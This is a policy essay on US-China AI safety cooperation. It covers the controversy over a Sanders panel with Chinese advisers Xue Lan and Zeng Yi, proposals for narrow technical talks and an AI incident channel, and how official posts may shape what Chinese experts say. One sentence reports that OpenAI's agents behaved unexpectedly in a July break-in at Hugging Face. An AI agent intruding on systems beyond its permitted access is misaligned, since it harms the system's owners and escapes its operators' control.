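Sanders had invited two academics, but Sobolik told Fox News that Americans should not "partner with foreign adversaries like the Chinese Communist Party" in discussing AI's harms, and Harrigan wrote as though Sanders had invited China itself. Treating the academics as the party's representatives makes sense only if the party controls which academics speak to foreigners. Neither man stated that assumption, but it supports a stronger argument than the suspicion that Xue or Zeng was insincere.

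Suppose five of ten Chinese experts think their country's AI rules work and the other five think the rules fail. If the government lets only the first five speak abroad, an American can question each of them, find them all honest, and still come away with a false picture. The distortion comes from excluding the other five, so nobody can detect it by judging the character of those who appear.

The Chinese government decides who sits on its expert committees, and those seats were part of what made Zeng and Xue worth inviting. The government may therefore have influenced the choice of guests before Sanders invited them. Sanders's supporters can point out that he chose the guests and that Xue thanked him for the invitation. Both men also have standing outside China, as Sanders introduced Zeng as a member of a UN advisory board on AI and Xue as a senior fellow at Brookings.

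A better reply is that Beijing's selection of the guests cannot explain why people it did not select agree with them. Hinton and Krueger also think AI might wipe out humanity. Singer and colleagues found that this concern is a minority position in Chinese AI policy, so Zeng was not just repeating the usual official line. The government may still tolerate that view because it is useful abroad. Critics inside China may have to keep quiet about the quality of Chinese regulation, so agreement on that subject among any number of approved speakers would prove little.

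### Bessent's two roles

Bessent later led the American side of official AI talks with China. On May 14, soon after his post, he told CNBC at the Beijing summit that American and Chinese delegations were discussing AI guardrails. They planned a protocol to stop criminals and other non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models, according to *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026). In June he described himself as "one of the point people on our AI policy," according to Semafor's *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*.

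His view of China seems to have stayed much the same despite his change of job. In May he said that Beijing was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead. In June he said that America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, according to *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). Some AI safety advocates agree with him that the United States needs leverage. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, said that Washington must talk to China "from a position of strength," according to *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (Axios, 2026).

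Negotiating with a government differs from taking its experts' advice on domestic law. In a negotiation, everyone knows whom the Chinese delegation represents. The Americans bring their own experts and can withhold a concession until China offers something in return. If a Chinese adviser persuades a senator to support stricter American rules, China benefits without giving anything up. Bessent can therefore negotiate with China and still refuse its advisers' help with American legislation.

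This is also the strongest form of Sobolik's objection. He thought Sanders's concerns were overstated but said he respected them, and he agreed that the country should ask about child safety, job losses and the effects on communities. Americans can settle most of those questions without Chinese help.

The distinction is less clear in practice. Bessent expected the official dialogue to cover testing models before release, but whether and how American companies must test their models is a question of domestic regulation. Bessent could reply that the United States would be free to ignore anything it heard from the Chinese, but Sanders and his colleagues were just as free to ignore Xue and Zeng. Xue and Zeng also spent much of their time discussing the kind of international cooperation that Bessent went on to negotiate. His post therefore misdescribed the event, although he did not contradict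 himself.

Sanders's comparison with Trump has a similar weakness. Trump does not ask Xi which laws Congress should pass, so the comparison is a better defense of contact with China than of taking Chinese advice. It does work against critics who oppose any cooperation, such as Jack Butler of The Wall Street Journal's opinion section. In *Bernie the Dupe*, Butler imagined being asked whether America should collaborate with China on AI and answered "No." He compared Sanders to Henry Wallace, the former vice president who trusted the Soviet Union, and recalled that the Soviets often broke their agreements and complied only under credible American force. That history is a reason to want enforceable agreements, but it does not justify refusing to talk. If it did, it would also rule out Bessent's dialogue.

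Sanders himself welcomed the official talks. On May 11, *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks* asked that top scientists be free to share technical information and agree on red lines for dangerous AI behavior. In September he called for a treaty with China that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Anyone drafting such a treaty would need to know what Chinese experts think. The critics have a stronger case for leaving Chinese advisers out of decisions on the data center moratorium, which is a purely American measure.

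### The speaker and the claim

Bessent, Harrigan, Sobolik and Andreessen commented before the panel, so they could object only to the speakers. Some who wrote afterwards also focused largely on the speakers. Butler, for example, cited China's surveillance and repression of minorities as reasons not to trust the Communist Party. Those are good reasons to distrust the party, but they don't show whether Zeng was right that nobody knows how to keep superintelligence safe.

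Listeners can fairly discount a claim because of who makes it when they have to take the speaker's word for it. Xue's praise for Chinese regulation is such a claim, and a Chinese adviser's assurance that Beijing would keep a promise would be another. Discounting is also fair when a speaker chooses which facts to present and nobody else present knows the rest. It is much less justified when the speaker gives reasons that others can check, or when people who don't share the speaker's interests reach the same conclusion from their own evidence.

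Discounting a Chinese adviser's opinion, even for good reason, only returns American lawmakers to what they had reason to believe before they heard it. It does not show that the opposite is true. If they rejected every safety rule that such an adviser praised, they would sometimes reject rules that protect Americans.

Sanders has objected to a speaker in the same way. When the Post's editorial board called one of his proposals his "worst idea yet," he replied that Jeff Bezos, who owns the paper, was spending $200 billion on AI and robotics, according to Common Dreams. Readers had good reason to want to know that, just as viewers of the panel did to want to know about Xue's and Zeng's posts. But Bezos's investments could not show that the board was wrong, and Sanders still had to answer its arguments.

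## The case for narrow talks that do not depend on trust

People can learn from someone whose motives they suspect, as long as they can test what he tells them. If a Chinese laboratory describes a way to trick a chatbot into giving dangerous instructions, an American company can try the trick on its own models the same day. If it works, the company has found a weakness to repair, whatever the Chinese engineers hoped to gain by sharing it. Supporters of narrow talks look for subjects like this one, which both sides would gain from discussing even if each cares only about itself. Their case therefore does not depend on whether Chinese experts are disinterested.

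Most supporters of narrow talks work at American research institutes. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Scott Singer (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace called for official talks on only the most extreme risks, starting with how to test models for them. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings commentary, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recommended a regular exchange of technical practices with no bargaining. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, have designed a channel for reporting AI incidents. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, is warier of China and wants tighter export controls, but he thinks the two countries can still cooperate on AI safety.

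The Sanders panel was a poor exchange by their standards, no matter how honest the guests were. It ranged from children's chatbots to human extinction and offered little that an engineer in either country could use.

### What went wrong in Geneva

The official dialogue in Geneva in May 2024 is the usual example of how such talks fail. According to Singer, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese sent foreign-policy specialists who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side, according to MacCarthy and Schonander, who wrote that the discussion turned to politics and trade.

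Other accounts make the Americans look less expert. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says technical expertise was "sorely lacking" in Geneva and blames both governments for sending generalists. Chhabra and Center ran technology policy, which is different from testing models. China's science and industry ministries, economic planning commission and internet regulator also took part in a supporting role, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

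The clearer mismatch was over purpose. Geopolitechs thought Beijing saw the dialogue as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had seen earlier climate talks. Washington wanted a specialized channel for managing risks from AI. A Chinese diplomat whose job was to improve relations had good reason to raise export controls, one of Beijing's main complaints, and would have done so however many engineers the Americans sent. The two governments needed to agree on the meeting's purpose before they chose whom to send.

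### Conditions for a useful exchange

Self-interest can replace trust only if each side is better off when the other is well informed, which requires a danger both take seriously. Singer thought this shared concern was missing in 2024 but had since appeared. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the lab's results resembled his company's. MacCarthy and Schonander traced the revival of official talks to Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown weaknesses in software. A model with that skill could help criminals attack banks or power grids in either country.

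Governments that see the same danger are also less likely to demand concessions in exchange for talking. A government that thinks it is doing the other a favor will want something in return. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, IAPS researchers Elmgren and Koh acknowledge a common American worry that China will demand concessions just for taking part. They answer that neither government has a reason to use the talks as leverage if both expect to benefit.

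The agenda has to stay narrow enough for specialists to make progress. MacCarthy and Schonander suggested three subjects: cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could wreck critical infrastructure. Tsinghua CISS has proposed an overlapping list, taken from the International AI Safety Report, a research review by experts from many countries. The list covers misuse by nonstate actors, malfunctions and "systemic risks." The last category could include almost anything, including AI's effects on jobs, so the two sides would have to narrow it.

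A narrow agenda also means leaving out subjects that one side would use to weaken the other. Chinese companies release most of their models openly, so anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. MacCarthy and Schonander thought the two countries should work on making open models safer, but that Washington should not press China to restrict them. Beijing would see such pressure as an attempt to hold back its companies, and the Trump administration itself encourages American open models.

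Each delegation needs people who understand the technology and people with the authority to act on what they hear. MacCarthy and Schonander mentioned a rumor that Beijing might send Cai Qi, one of the party's seven top leaders. His presence would show that Xi cared about the talks, but an American engineer could not usefully discuss test design with him. They advised Washington to send officials of matching political rank, along with technical experts from the relevant agencies.

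Regular meetings, unlike a single summit, let each side judge the other by results. An American agency that receives a testing method in March can try it and report back in June. If the method was useless, or if the Chinese side keeps taking advice and offering none, the Americans can share less. Regular meetings need staff who stay in their jobs, and the Geneva channel did not survive the change of administration in Washington.

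### Chips for safety

In a "chips for safety" deal, the United States would ease its export controls on advanced chips, and China would promise stronger safety measures in return. Singer wrote that Washington should reject such a deal now, as it did in 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander ruled out a similar trade, in which China would get more powerful chips for restraining its open-source models.

Neither commentary explains the objection at length, but the two halves of the trade are unequal. Anyone can count chips, and the seller cannot take them back once they are running in a Chinese data center. A promise to test models carefully is hard to check and easy to abandon. The chips would also let Chinese companies train more powerful models, increasing the danger the promise was meant to reduce. And the trade could encourage a government that already has its own reasons to prevent AI accidents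 to wait until Washington offered something in return.

Fu Ying and others who blame American restrictions for the lack of cooperation could answer that China will not take part seriously while Washington refuses to discuss China's main complaint. The talks in September and November went ahead despite the controls, which shows that China will attend but not that it will share anything valuable.

Keeping trade out of the talks also restricts the Americans. Export controls exist to limit what Chinese AI can do, and MacCarthy and Schonander warned against using safety discussions for the same purpose. The official dialogue separates safety from trade less than they wanted, because Bessent and He Lifeng lead both sets of talks and could easily link a concession in one to progress in the other.

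McGuire, as MacCarthy and Schonander quote him, also wants talks to be "narrowly focused on AI safety issues and not cover export controls." But he hopes they will produce agreements that put some constraints on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on America's. If the United States accepts a limit only because China does, it has to know whether China is complying, which brings back the problem of trust. McGuire's proposal therefore depends on verifying compliance, while an exchange of testing methods does not.

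MacCarthy and Schonander avoid the problem by giving up negotiation. They adopt a call from Matt Sheehan, also at Carnegie, that the two countries pursue AI safety "in parallel." Each side would explain what it has learned and then take precautions for its own reasons, without waiting for the other. Their example is the 2024 Lima statement on nuclear weapons. Each government already wanted humans to control these weapons, so neither's policy depended on a promise from the other. The diplomats had to negotiate only when and how to announce their shared position.

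The drawback of this modest approach is that parallel action cannot produce a precaution that each country would take only if the other did too, such as a slowdown that would make its companies lose their lead. Krueger and Tegmark most want precautions of this kind. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* urged the two governments to discuss the speed of development in September. But Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A joint slowdown would require him to change that policy, but an exchange without obligations would not.

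### What rivals can discuss safely

Even a sincere conversation about safety can help a rival. In *Topics for track IIs*, an IAPS brief on unofficial dialogues, Guest and Williams (2024) distinguished two ways this can happen. The first, which they called proliferation, is that participants may pass on knowledge that helps the other country build more dangerous systems. The second is that participants may reveal how capable their own country's systems are when their government wants to keep that secret.

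Researchers can reveal secrets without stating them. If an American mentions that a company has started checking its unreleased model for the ability to design pathogens, a Chinese listener may conclude that the model is close to having this ability. An engineer who explains in detail how a company checks a model for misuse may reveal facts about its design or training data. Some safety techniques also improve the product. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce answers that people prefer, makes a model easier to control and more useful.

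Guest and Williams looked for topics that avoid both dangers. Participants can compare experiences with regulation, discuss published research and debate which uses of AI both countries should rule out. They also suggested a technical subject, the safety of systems that interact with one another. In the "flash crash" of 2010, for example, automated trading programs helped send American share prices plunging within minutes. Research on preventing such failures concerns how systems interact, so it is less likely to make any one of them more powerful. Guest and Williams acknowledged that participants would often learn more if they could use secret information. They left out the risk that attending makes a participant a target for spies, which a careful choice of topics does little to reduce.

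Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examined four areas of technical research. For each area, they asked whether cooperation would advance dangerous AI in general, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information or create an opportunity for sabotage. They judged that rivals could cooperate more easily on verification and shared protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations. They reasoned from examples and did not observe any joint project or measure how much information leaked from one.

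Verification research develops ways to check claims, such as a company's statement of how much computing power it used to train a model. Learning to measure computing power does not make the model better, so the first risk is small. The second is manageable if the parties agree in advance on what they will check. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let others fly over their territory to take photographs, but only with approved sensors of a set resolution. The risk of exposing secrets is more serious. To build a checking device into a chip, researchers may need to know how the chip works, and inspectors in a data center may see how the owner protects it. Some proposed devices would work without this knowledge of the chip. A dishonest partner could also hide a flaw in the device and use it to cheat later. Bucknall and colleagues suggested developing the technology in public and paying outsiders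 to find flaws, which would make a deliberate flaw harder to hide.

Evaluations measure what a model can do, and cooperating on them becomes risky when the ability being tested is dangerous. Measuring an ability does not directly increase it, although developers may compete for a high score. But evaluators often need special techniques to get a model's best performance, and a rival can use the same techniques on its own models. Bucknall and colleagues cite the instruction to "think step by step," which improved results on many tasks and which some developers later built into their products. Anyone who wants a model with a dangerous skill can also use a good test of that skill to measure progress. Testing a model's ability to attack computer networks may require knowledge of their real weaknesses. Joint tests may also require each side to have special access to the other's model, which creates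 an opportunity for theft or tampering.

Singer co-wrote the paper, yet a year later he proposed starting official talks with the testing of models for extreme risks, which the paper had described as one of the harder subjects. He dealt with the difficulty by limiting what each side should disclose. The two could discuss how to organize a "red team," a group that tries to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the fault. They should not reveal the prompts they use to extract sensitive data, or any specialist knowledge of biology they have given a model. These limits are sensible, but they exclude much of what a tester would most like to know. Officials would learn how the other country organizes its tests, but much less about how well those tests find problems.

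Siddiqui also led *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), written with McGlynn, Ding and others to identify subjects that already concern both countries. They read 44 policy and corporate documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, in the original languages. They sorted 430 quotations by the risk or governance method each one mentioned, using categories adapted from an existing archive of AI rules. Where both countries' documents raised a subject, the researchers graded the overlap as strong, moderate or weak. They found strong or moderate overlap on several subjects, including algorithmic transparency, system reliability and the need to involve many groups in governance.

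The findings are a rough guide to an agenda. The American part of the sample relied on Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump had rescinded by the time the study appeared. The two countries may also use similar words for different aims. A Chinese regulator may want transparency to control what an algorithm recommends to the public, while an American one may want it to find out whether a bank's software discriminates. Even so, the documents show that an official from either country could raise these subjects without departing from what his own side had published.

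A promising topic is one that both countries care about and can discuss without giving either a military advantage. The ordinary reliability of AI models does well on both counts. Whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon is more urgent but much riskier to discuss in detail, so narrow talks are easiest to hold on subjects where the least is at stake.

### A channel for AI incidents

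An incident channel is the most concrete proposal for exchange between rivals, and both governments have accepted the idea. Bessent has described it as a way to warn quickly of serious AI incidents, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Its designers still have to decide which incidents count as serious and who is responsible for reporting them.

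Elmgren and Koh proposed their answers after the May summit and called them provisional. A malfunction, misuse, security breach or unexpected behavior of an AI system would qualify for a notice if it endangers human life or property and demands an urgent, large-scale response. A notice could follow if a thief steals a powerful model and spreads it across the internet, or if an autonomous system attacks infrastructure in several countries, but not if a model slowly becomes less accurate. The notices would be voluntary and would contain technical facts, with no judgment about who was to blame.

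The July break-in at Hugging Face shows how much depends on this wording. OpenAI's agents behaved unexpectedly, but it is less clear that the intrusion demanded a large-scale response, and both companies were American. Under a strict reading, Washington would have had nothing to report, although Chinese officials would surely want to know that agents could do this.

Elmgren and Koh suggested that the State Department, which already runs a center for exchanging notices about nuclear weapons, handle the American end. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, would supply technical advice. In China, the foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main AI regulator, or the CAC could take the lead. Elmgren and Koh preferred civilian agencies because political quarrels tend to disrupt military contacts first.

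The history of existing hotlines supports that preference. Elmgren and Koh noted that calls on a telephone link between the two defense ministries require 48 hours' notice, which is far too slow for a cyberattack. They also wrote that calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided near Hainan in 2001. They therefore want officials to use the AI channel for routine messages, so that it works in an emergency.

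IAPS has also studied a more successful precedent, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which the two countries' defense chiefs signed in 1998 and which provides for regular meetings about safety at sea and in the air. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, concluded from it and similar arrangements that such dialogues can last if they meet regularly, keep to a narrow subject and benefit both sides. In the AI body they propose, the two sides would agree on definitions, exchange routine information, set up the procedure for notices and review incidents afterwards. The review could be the most useful part, because officials who have just misread each other's messages can work out why before the next emergency.

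However, in August 2022 China canceled the meetings held under the maritime agreement after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. They resumed only in 2024. This precedent is evidence that a narrow dialogue can recover from a crisis, but it is weaker evidence that the dialogue will work during one.

An incident channel also needs more trust than an exchange of testing methods. If Beijing reports that a Chinese system has attacked an American port by mistake, Washington cannot confirm this in the first hour, and a government that had attacked on purpose might send the same message. Elmgren and Koh would leave clearly hostile acts to other channels, but a wrong guess in a doubtful case could start a conflict. A notice can still help if it contains facts the other side can check, such as how to recognize the runaway system and shut it out. American engineers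 can try those instructions without believing Beijing's explanation of the attack.

Governments also cannot warn each other about incidents they have not heard of. Lee and Hedlin argued in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that both countries must fix this first. No US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Some states have passed such laws, but two federal bills have stalled in Congress. The accord that leading companies signed at the White House in September commits them to finding and correcting safety problems, but it does not require them to tell a regulator and sets no deadline. China's regulator has more power over companies and has recently required safety tests and protection against loss of control. But several ministries share supervision, and none specializes in the safety of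 advanced AI.

Elmgren and Koh agreed that weak domestic reporting could cause confusion, but they did not want to wait for it to improve, because the risks are growing and the channel will take time to build. Starting with the channel seems better for incidents that a government can notice without a company's help, such as an attack on a power grid. For failures inside a laboratory, Lee and Hedlin are right that governments would have little to share through a channel. It might even do harm, because if Chinese officials asked about a suspicious American system and American officials truthfully replied that they knew nothing, the Chinese officials might think they were lying.

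### Visas, export law and mismatched agencies

Bringing the right people together is difficult even when both governments approve. In 2020 Trump barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to China's military technology programs from entering the United States, and Biden kept the ban. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting America, partly for fear they would reveal secrets. Organizers can hold meetings in a third country, as CISS and Brookings did in Munich. They can also use video, as Sanders did, but few people will discuss the weaknesses of an unreleased model on a call that someone may be recording.

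Export law limits what participants can tell each other. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen can count as an export, even in an office in California. Published research is generally exempt, which is another reason to build a discussion around it. Bucknall and colleagues noted that universities may also ask researchers to check foreign partners against sanctions lists and their research topic against the Commerce Department's list of controlled items. These checks have not ended cooperation. By their count, researchers in China overtook those in Britain in 2017 as Americans' most frequent foreign co-authors on AI safety papers, although most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author.

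American export restrictions complicate talks with some Chinese institutions. In March 2025 the Commerce Department put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a member of CnAISDA, on the Entity List. American exporters generally need a license to send technology to organizations on that list. Asia Society thought the listing would make the academy an awkward participant, even though it does not forbid conversation.

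Access to models causes further suspicion. Chinese researchers have argued that they cannot assess a system's safety without using it, and American officials can easily take this as a request for American technology. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. They advised leaving model access off the agenda. This leaves access unequal, because Americans can download and test most Chinese models without asking anyone. A Chinese delegation may reasonably feel that it has less to gain from comparing test results when it cannot check the American ones.

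The agencies do not match either. CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department and has agreements with leading developers to test their models, while its nominal Chinese counterpart, CnAISDA, is a network that does no testing itself, though some of its members do. CAISI is also weak given how much it has to do. Lee and Hedlin, who use its newer name, CAISSI, put its annual budget at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for the British AI Security Institute. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Because the Commerce Department also enforces export controls, Chinese officials may doubt that CAISI's questions are only about safety.

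Other American agencies have expertise that they cannot easily share. Since 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration has tested, under top-secret conditions, whether Anthropic's models could help someone obtain nuclear weapons. Asia Society saw weapons of mass destruction as perhaps the easiest subject for early technical talks, because neither government wants knowledge of them to spread. But that shared interest in secrecy also limits what the two sides can tell each other. Asia Society considered cyberattacks more delicate, given Chinese operations against American infrastructure.

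Companies hold much of the best knowledge. Singer wanted the US government to work closely with leading developers, both to draw on their expertise and to avoid giving away trade secrets, while keeping their commercial interests in mind. Narrow talks take much the same approach to Chinese experts, using what they know without assuming that they are disinterested.

China's foreign ministry can negotiate but has little technical capacity, so it relies on outside specialists, including those at Xue's institute at Tsinghua. Asia Society expected people such as Zeng, Yao and Zhou Bowen to be the most likely source of technical knowledge for an official channel, although none of them has authority to negotiate. It planned to watch whether Beijing put Zeng on its delegation as a sign of how China would approach the talks. If he joined, his ties to the government would be useful to the American negotiators,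 who would need to know which of his technical suggestions Chinese officials were prepared to carry out.

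## How far Chinese advisory posts limit what their holders say

Xue Lan and Zeng Yi each hold several posts, none of which lets them issue binding orders. But public bodies back these posts, and officials decide how closely to listen to their holders. Critics of the Sanders panel inferred that the two men say what Beijing wants Americans to hear. Both have given public talks and signed joint statements for years, so readers can compare their views with the government's position at the time.

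### The posts

Xue chairs the national expert committee on AI governance, and Zeng is a member. Xue is the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), and Zeng runs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. According to MIRI, both are among the leaders of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA).

| Body | Who appoints and pays | What it can decide | Whether members speak for the state |
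|---|---|---|---|
| National expert committee | The Ministry of Science and Technology backs it; whether members receive pay is unclear | It writes principles and ethical norms, which do not have the force of law | No, they advise it |
| I-AIIG | Tsinghua, a state university | Nothing binding; it studies policy and makes recommendations | No, though the foreign ministry relies on its experts |
| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Accounts differ on whether it belongs to the city of Beijing or the Chinese Academy of Sciences | It appears to test Chinese models, with no known power to stop a release | No |
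| CnAISDA | Its member institutions run it with government support; who chooses its leaders is unclear | It represents China in talks with foreign safety institutes and advises the government | In part, though its exact relationship to the government is unclear |

Singer and colleagues described Zeng's institute as a safety institute for the city, while Asia Society placed it under the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state research body where he is a professor. In either case, he works under a public body.

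The posts overlap a good deal. I-AIIG supports the national committee that its dean chairs, and CnAISDA has a Tsinghua address and telephone number. An American who hears the same view from all three bodies may be hearing it from one small group of people.

In 2024 several groups in Beijing and Shanghai competed to become China's national AI safety institute, and websites appeared that claimed to represent one. Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June. In September he showed a slide during a talk at the United Nations that presented a similar network as roughly equivalent to a safety institute. The government eventually backed CnAISDA, a coalition of existing institutions, so it did not have to name a winner. Experts who compete for official recognition have a reason not to offend officials, even if nobody tells them what to say.

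Some members of the coalition have little to do with safety. One is the China Center for Information Industry Development, a research body under the industry ministry that coordinates more than twenty organizations, including the semiconductor industry's association. Singer and colleagues thought the center might be there to provide administrative support, or to represent AI developers' interests alongside the safety specialists.

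Xue's committee also answers to the science ministry, which deals mainly with research and innovation. Chatbots are regulated by a different agency, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which uses registration and security assessments to decide which generative AI services may open to the public. Its director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's Propaganda Department, as Asia Society noted. Xue therefore has no authority over the rules he described to Sanders, and criticizing them in detail would mean criticizing a more powerful agency.

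### How a post can shape what its holder says

A government that chooses its advisers carefully seldom needs to instruct them, because it can appoint people whose ideas it already likes. Xue's praise at the panel for "agile governance," meaning quick and lenient regulation, is a likely example. He probably believes in it, since he had written about it as a scholar and it is one of the eight principles his committee published in 2019. He had also helped design the system he was assessing, which would give him a reason to praise it even without pressure from the party.

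Officials can also withdraw access. The committee cannot pass laws, so its members have influence only as long as officials read what they write. An adviser who wants the leadership to take the risk of losing control of AI seriously might stay quiet about censorship so that officials keep listening.

Chinese authorities also restrict travel and publication. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that they had warned AI researchers to avoid the United States. In April 2020, CNN found notices from Chinese universities requiring a government task force to approve papers on the origin of the coronavirus before publication. These controls also cover researchers without advisory posts, so Xue and Zeng would still be subject to them if they resigned from the committee.

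Experts also censor themselves after seeing what happens to others. In December 2024 Gao Shanwen, chief economist at a state-owned brokerage, told a forum in Washington that China's true growth in recent years might have averaged about 2 percent, rather than the official figure of nearly 5 percent. The Wall Street Journal reported the following month that Xi had ordered an investigation and that the authorities had barred Gao from speaking in public. Xue and Zeng also have official connections and spoke to an American audience about conditions in China on the Sanders panel but, unlike Gao, neither contradicted the government on a subject central to its reputation.

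### Research on Chinese policy experts

Researchers have studied Chinese experts' influence more than their freedom to speak. In "The Influence of Think Tanks in the Chinese Policy Process" (2009), Xufeng Zhu analyzed a nationwide survey of several hundred think tanks. He found that semi-official think tanks relied on their administrative ties to the government for direct access to decision-makers, while nongovernmental ones depended more on their leaders' personal connections. Both kinds need access to officials, so experts who lose officials' goodwill also lose most of their influence.

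Zhu later compared several social policy reforms in "Policy Change and Expert Involvement in China" (2013). He argued that the role experts play depends on how much specialist knowledge a reform requires and on whether those who would lose from it are part of the government. AI safety requires much specialist knowledge, so officials are likely to listen to people like Zeng. But strict rules would hurt AI development, which several ministries exist to promote. By Zhu's reasoning, experts would probably find it easier to persuade officials to recognize a danger than to restrict Chinese companies.

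Zhu's survey predates Xi's coming to power in 2012, and it could not measure what experts left unsaid. Zhu also has close ties to Xue, one of the advisers in question. They co-wrote "Think Tanks in Transitional China" (2007), and Zhu teaches at the Tsinghua school of public policy, where Xue was once dean. Those ties don't discredit the findings, but they make outside research more valuable.

Elizabeth Perry, a political scientist at Harvard, offered a different explanation for academics' silence in "Educated Acquiescence" (2020). She argued that the Chinese state secures scholars' cooperation through rewards such as funding and status as well as through fear. She made a historical argument and did not measure how many scholars hold back. Her explanation fits the advisory posts well, since a seat on a national committee is a reward that scholars want to keep.

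Sheena Greitens and Rory Truex surveyed more than 500 scholars who study China, most of them working outside it, for "Repressive Experiences among China Scholars" (2020). About 9 percent said the Chinese authorities had "taken them for tea," a euphemism for questioning, in the previous ten years. About 5 percent reported trouble getting a visa. Direct pressure was uncommon, but most of the scholars considered self-censorship a concern in their field. Chinese advisers have more to lose because their jobs and families are usually in China, but the survey does not show how much more they hold back.

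The most relevant evidence on AI comes from the dozens of interviews by Singer and colleagues. The interviews show how a group of experts won government backing for CnAISDA, but they are less useful for learning what those experts avoid saying. An adviser who hides his real views because voicing them is risky would take the same risk by admitting this to a foreign researcher.

### The United Nations and help for poorer countries

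Even without candid interviews, one can look for points on which Xue and Zeng disagree with their government. An adviser may agree with officials out of obedience, caution or conviction, so disagreement is better evidence of independence, especially if it would embarrass or inconvenience the officials.

The two men stay close to the official position on international institutions. Beijing's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 and its action plan of July 2025 favor a large role for the UN. In a February 2026 interview excerpted in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng called for an effective international institution to coordinate AI governance and said that the UN's new scientific panel and dialogue should continue and go deeper. He also praised the Chinese initiative and said it deserved worldwide promotion.

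Xue was more critical of the UN. He told Sanders that international efforts, including the UN's, were not as effective as they should be. He also did not promote the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wants to base in Shanghai and which Xi had personally promoted in November 2025. It does not appear in Pekingnology's transcript of his answers or in the one I-AIIG posted. A spokesman with orders to advance Chinese diplomacy would probably have mentioned it, but a tactful speaker might have left it out because he knew how Americans would react.

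When Xue argued to Sanders for helping countries without advanced AI, he was making much the same argument that the Chinese government had been making at the UN since at least 2024. That year, Xue led the drafting of a paper that described AI safety as a global public good. His sympathy for poorer countries may be sincere, but listeners can infer little from it about his independence, because he would probably have said the same thing if he were following instructions.

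His objection to talk of an AI race also had official precedent. At Davos in January 2025, one of China's seven most senior leaders had warned against unrestrained AI competition, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025).

Other Chinese experts agree with their government on much of this but sometimes disagree with one another. Concordia AI collected views that several of them published around Trump's visit to Beijing in May. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote that AI governance must include developing countries and not become a club for a few technological powers. An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading foreign policy think tank, argued that only China and the United States could lead the world toward an effective framework. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua considered a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and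 wanted more detailed rules instead.

Chinese experts can disagree in public about how to cooperate with Washington, but in Concordia AI's summaries, none of them criticized China's own AI regulation. That may be because they were writing about diplomacy, though American experts who write about talks with China often criticize Washington as well.

### Weaknesses in Chinese regulation

Xue admitted to Sanders that Chinese regulation has weaknesses, but he named none. The admission was probably deliberate, since his institute, Tsinghua University's I-AIIG, kept it in the transcript. I-AIIG had left it out of its news report on the panel, published a week earlier, which instead described China's method as a way to balance innovation with safety.

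Chinese leaders say similar things about their own system. In July 2024 the party's Central Committee set the goal of creating a system to supervise AI safety, which implied that China did not yet have an adequate one. In September 2026 the head of the Ministry of State Security called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks, according to *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. An adviser who admits to unnamed problems is therefore saying only what officials have already implied.

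Xue's omissions are more revealing. He cited China's 2023 measures on generative AI as an example of rules that keep up with new technology. The measures require companies to assess the safety of their services, but Singer and colleagues found that these assessments focus mainly on preventing politically sensitive content. Xue did not mention this. When Sanders asked about children, Xue spoke of rules to keep information safe and accurate, and again said nothing about political censorship.

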